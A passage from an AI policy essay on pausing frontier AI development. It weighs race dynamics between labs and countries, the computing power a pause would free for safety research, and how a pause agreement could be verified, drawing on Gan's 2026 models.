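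The US government also opposed a slowdown. President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*, 2026). On September 29, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast they develop AI (Gan, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, 2026). Audits can find problems in a system, but their conclusions will be out of date if a stronger system replaces it before they finish.

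### Rivals who do not slow down

The usual objection to a pause is that somebody else will continue. Suppose two developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing the same catastrophe. The total risk is 19 percent. If one slows down and cuts its risk to 2 percent, the total falls only to about 12 percent. If both do so, it falls to about 4 percent.

Gan finds a similar pattern in a model of three competing laboratories. Each wants to finish first and considers only its own share of the losses from a catastrophe. They race through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of disaster. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 4.1 percent. When only one laboratory follows the slower pace, the others slow down only part of the way. Because Gan set the strength of competition to make the laboratories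 race at the assumed speed, the model cannot show how strongly real companies would respond. But the direction of the result is plausible, because laboratories that don't slow down can still win the prize for finishing first.

A slower leader could also lose its position to another country. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The one-year limit in his first paper comes from this estimate. The estimate supports a pause of some months, since the leader would probably still be ahead afterwards. It is a poor argument against pausing at all, unless the rival is likely to be more dangerous and a small loss of the lead would matter a great deal.

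A lead also does less for safety if the company uses it for other things. In Gan's model, a company that pauses its research on new abilities can give the spare computing power to safety research or to customers. Safety knowledge grows at half the usual rate if customers get all the company's computing power, and at just over twice the usual rate if the spare power goes to safety research. A pause of the same length therefore produces more than four times as much safety knowledge in the second case.

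Companies could also do more safety research without pausing. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates that taking computing power from customers and using most of it for safety research early on would cut the risk from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any new ability. A starting risk of 25 percent would fall to 14 percent. These figures rest on the same assumptions about how well safety research works, but they suggest that rivalry is only a partial excuse, because a company can improve its safety without giving up its lead, although its customers would receive less in the meantime.

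Checking how a company uses a pause may be difficult. Outsiders can detect large computing centres and tell whether they are training a model or serving customers, but have more difficulty distinguishing safety research from work that also makes the model more capable. A pause of fixed length ends on schedule even if no tests have been done, so an agreement could instead name the tests that a developer must complete before expansion resumes, and require the developer to give outside evaluators the results.
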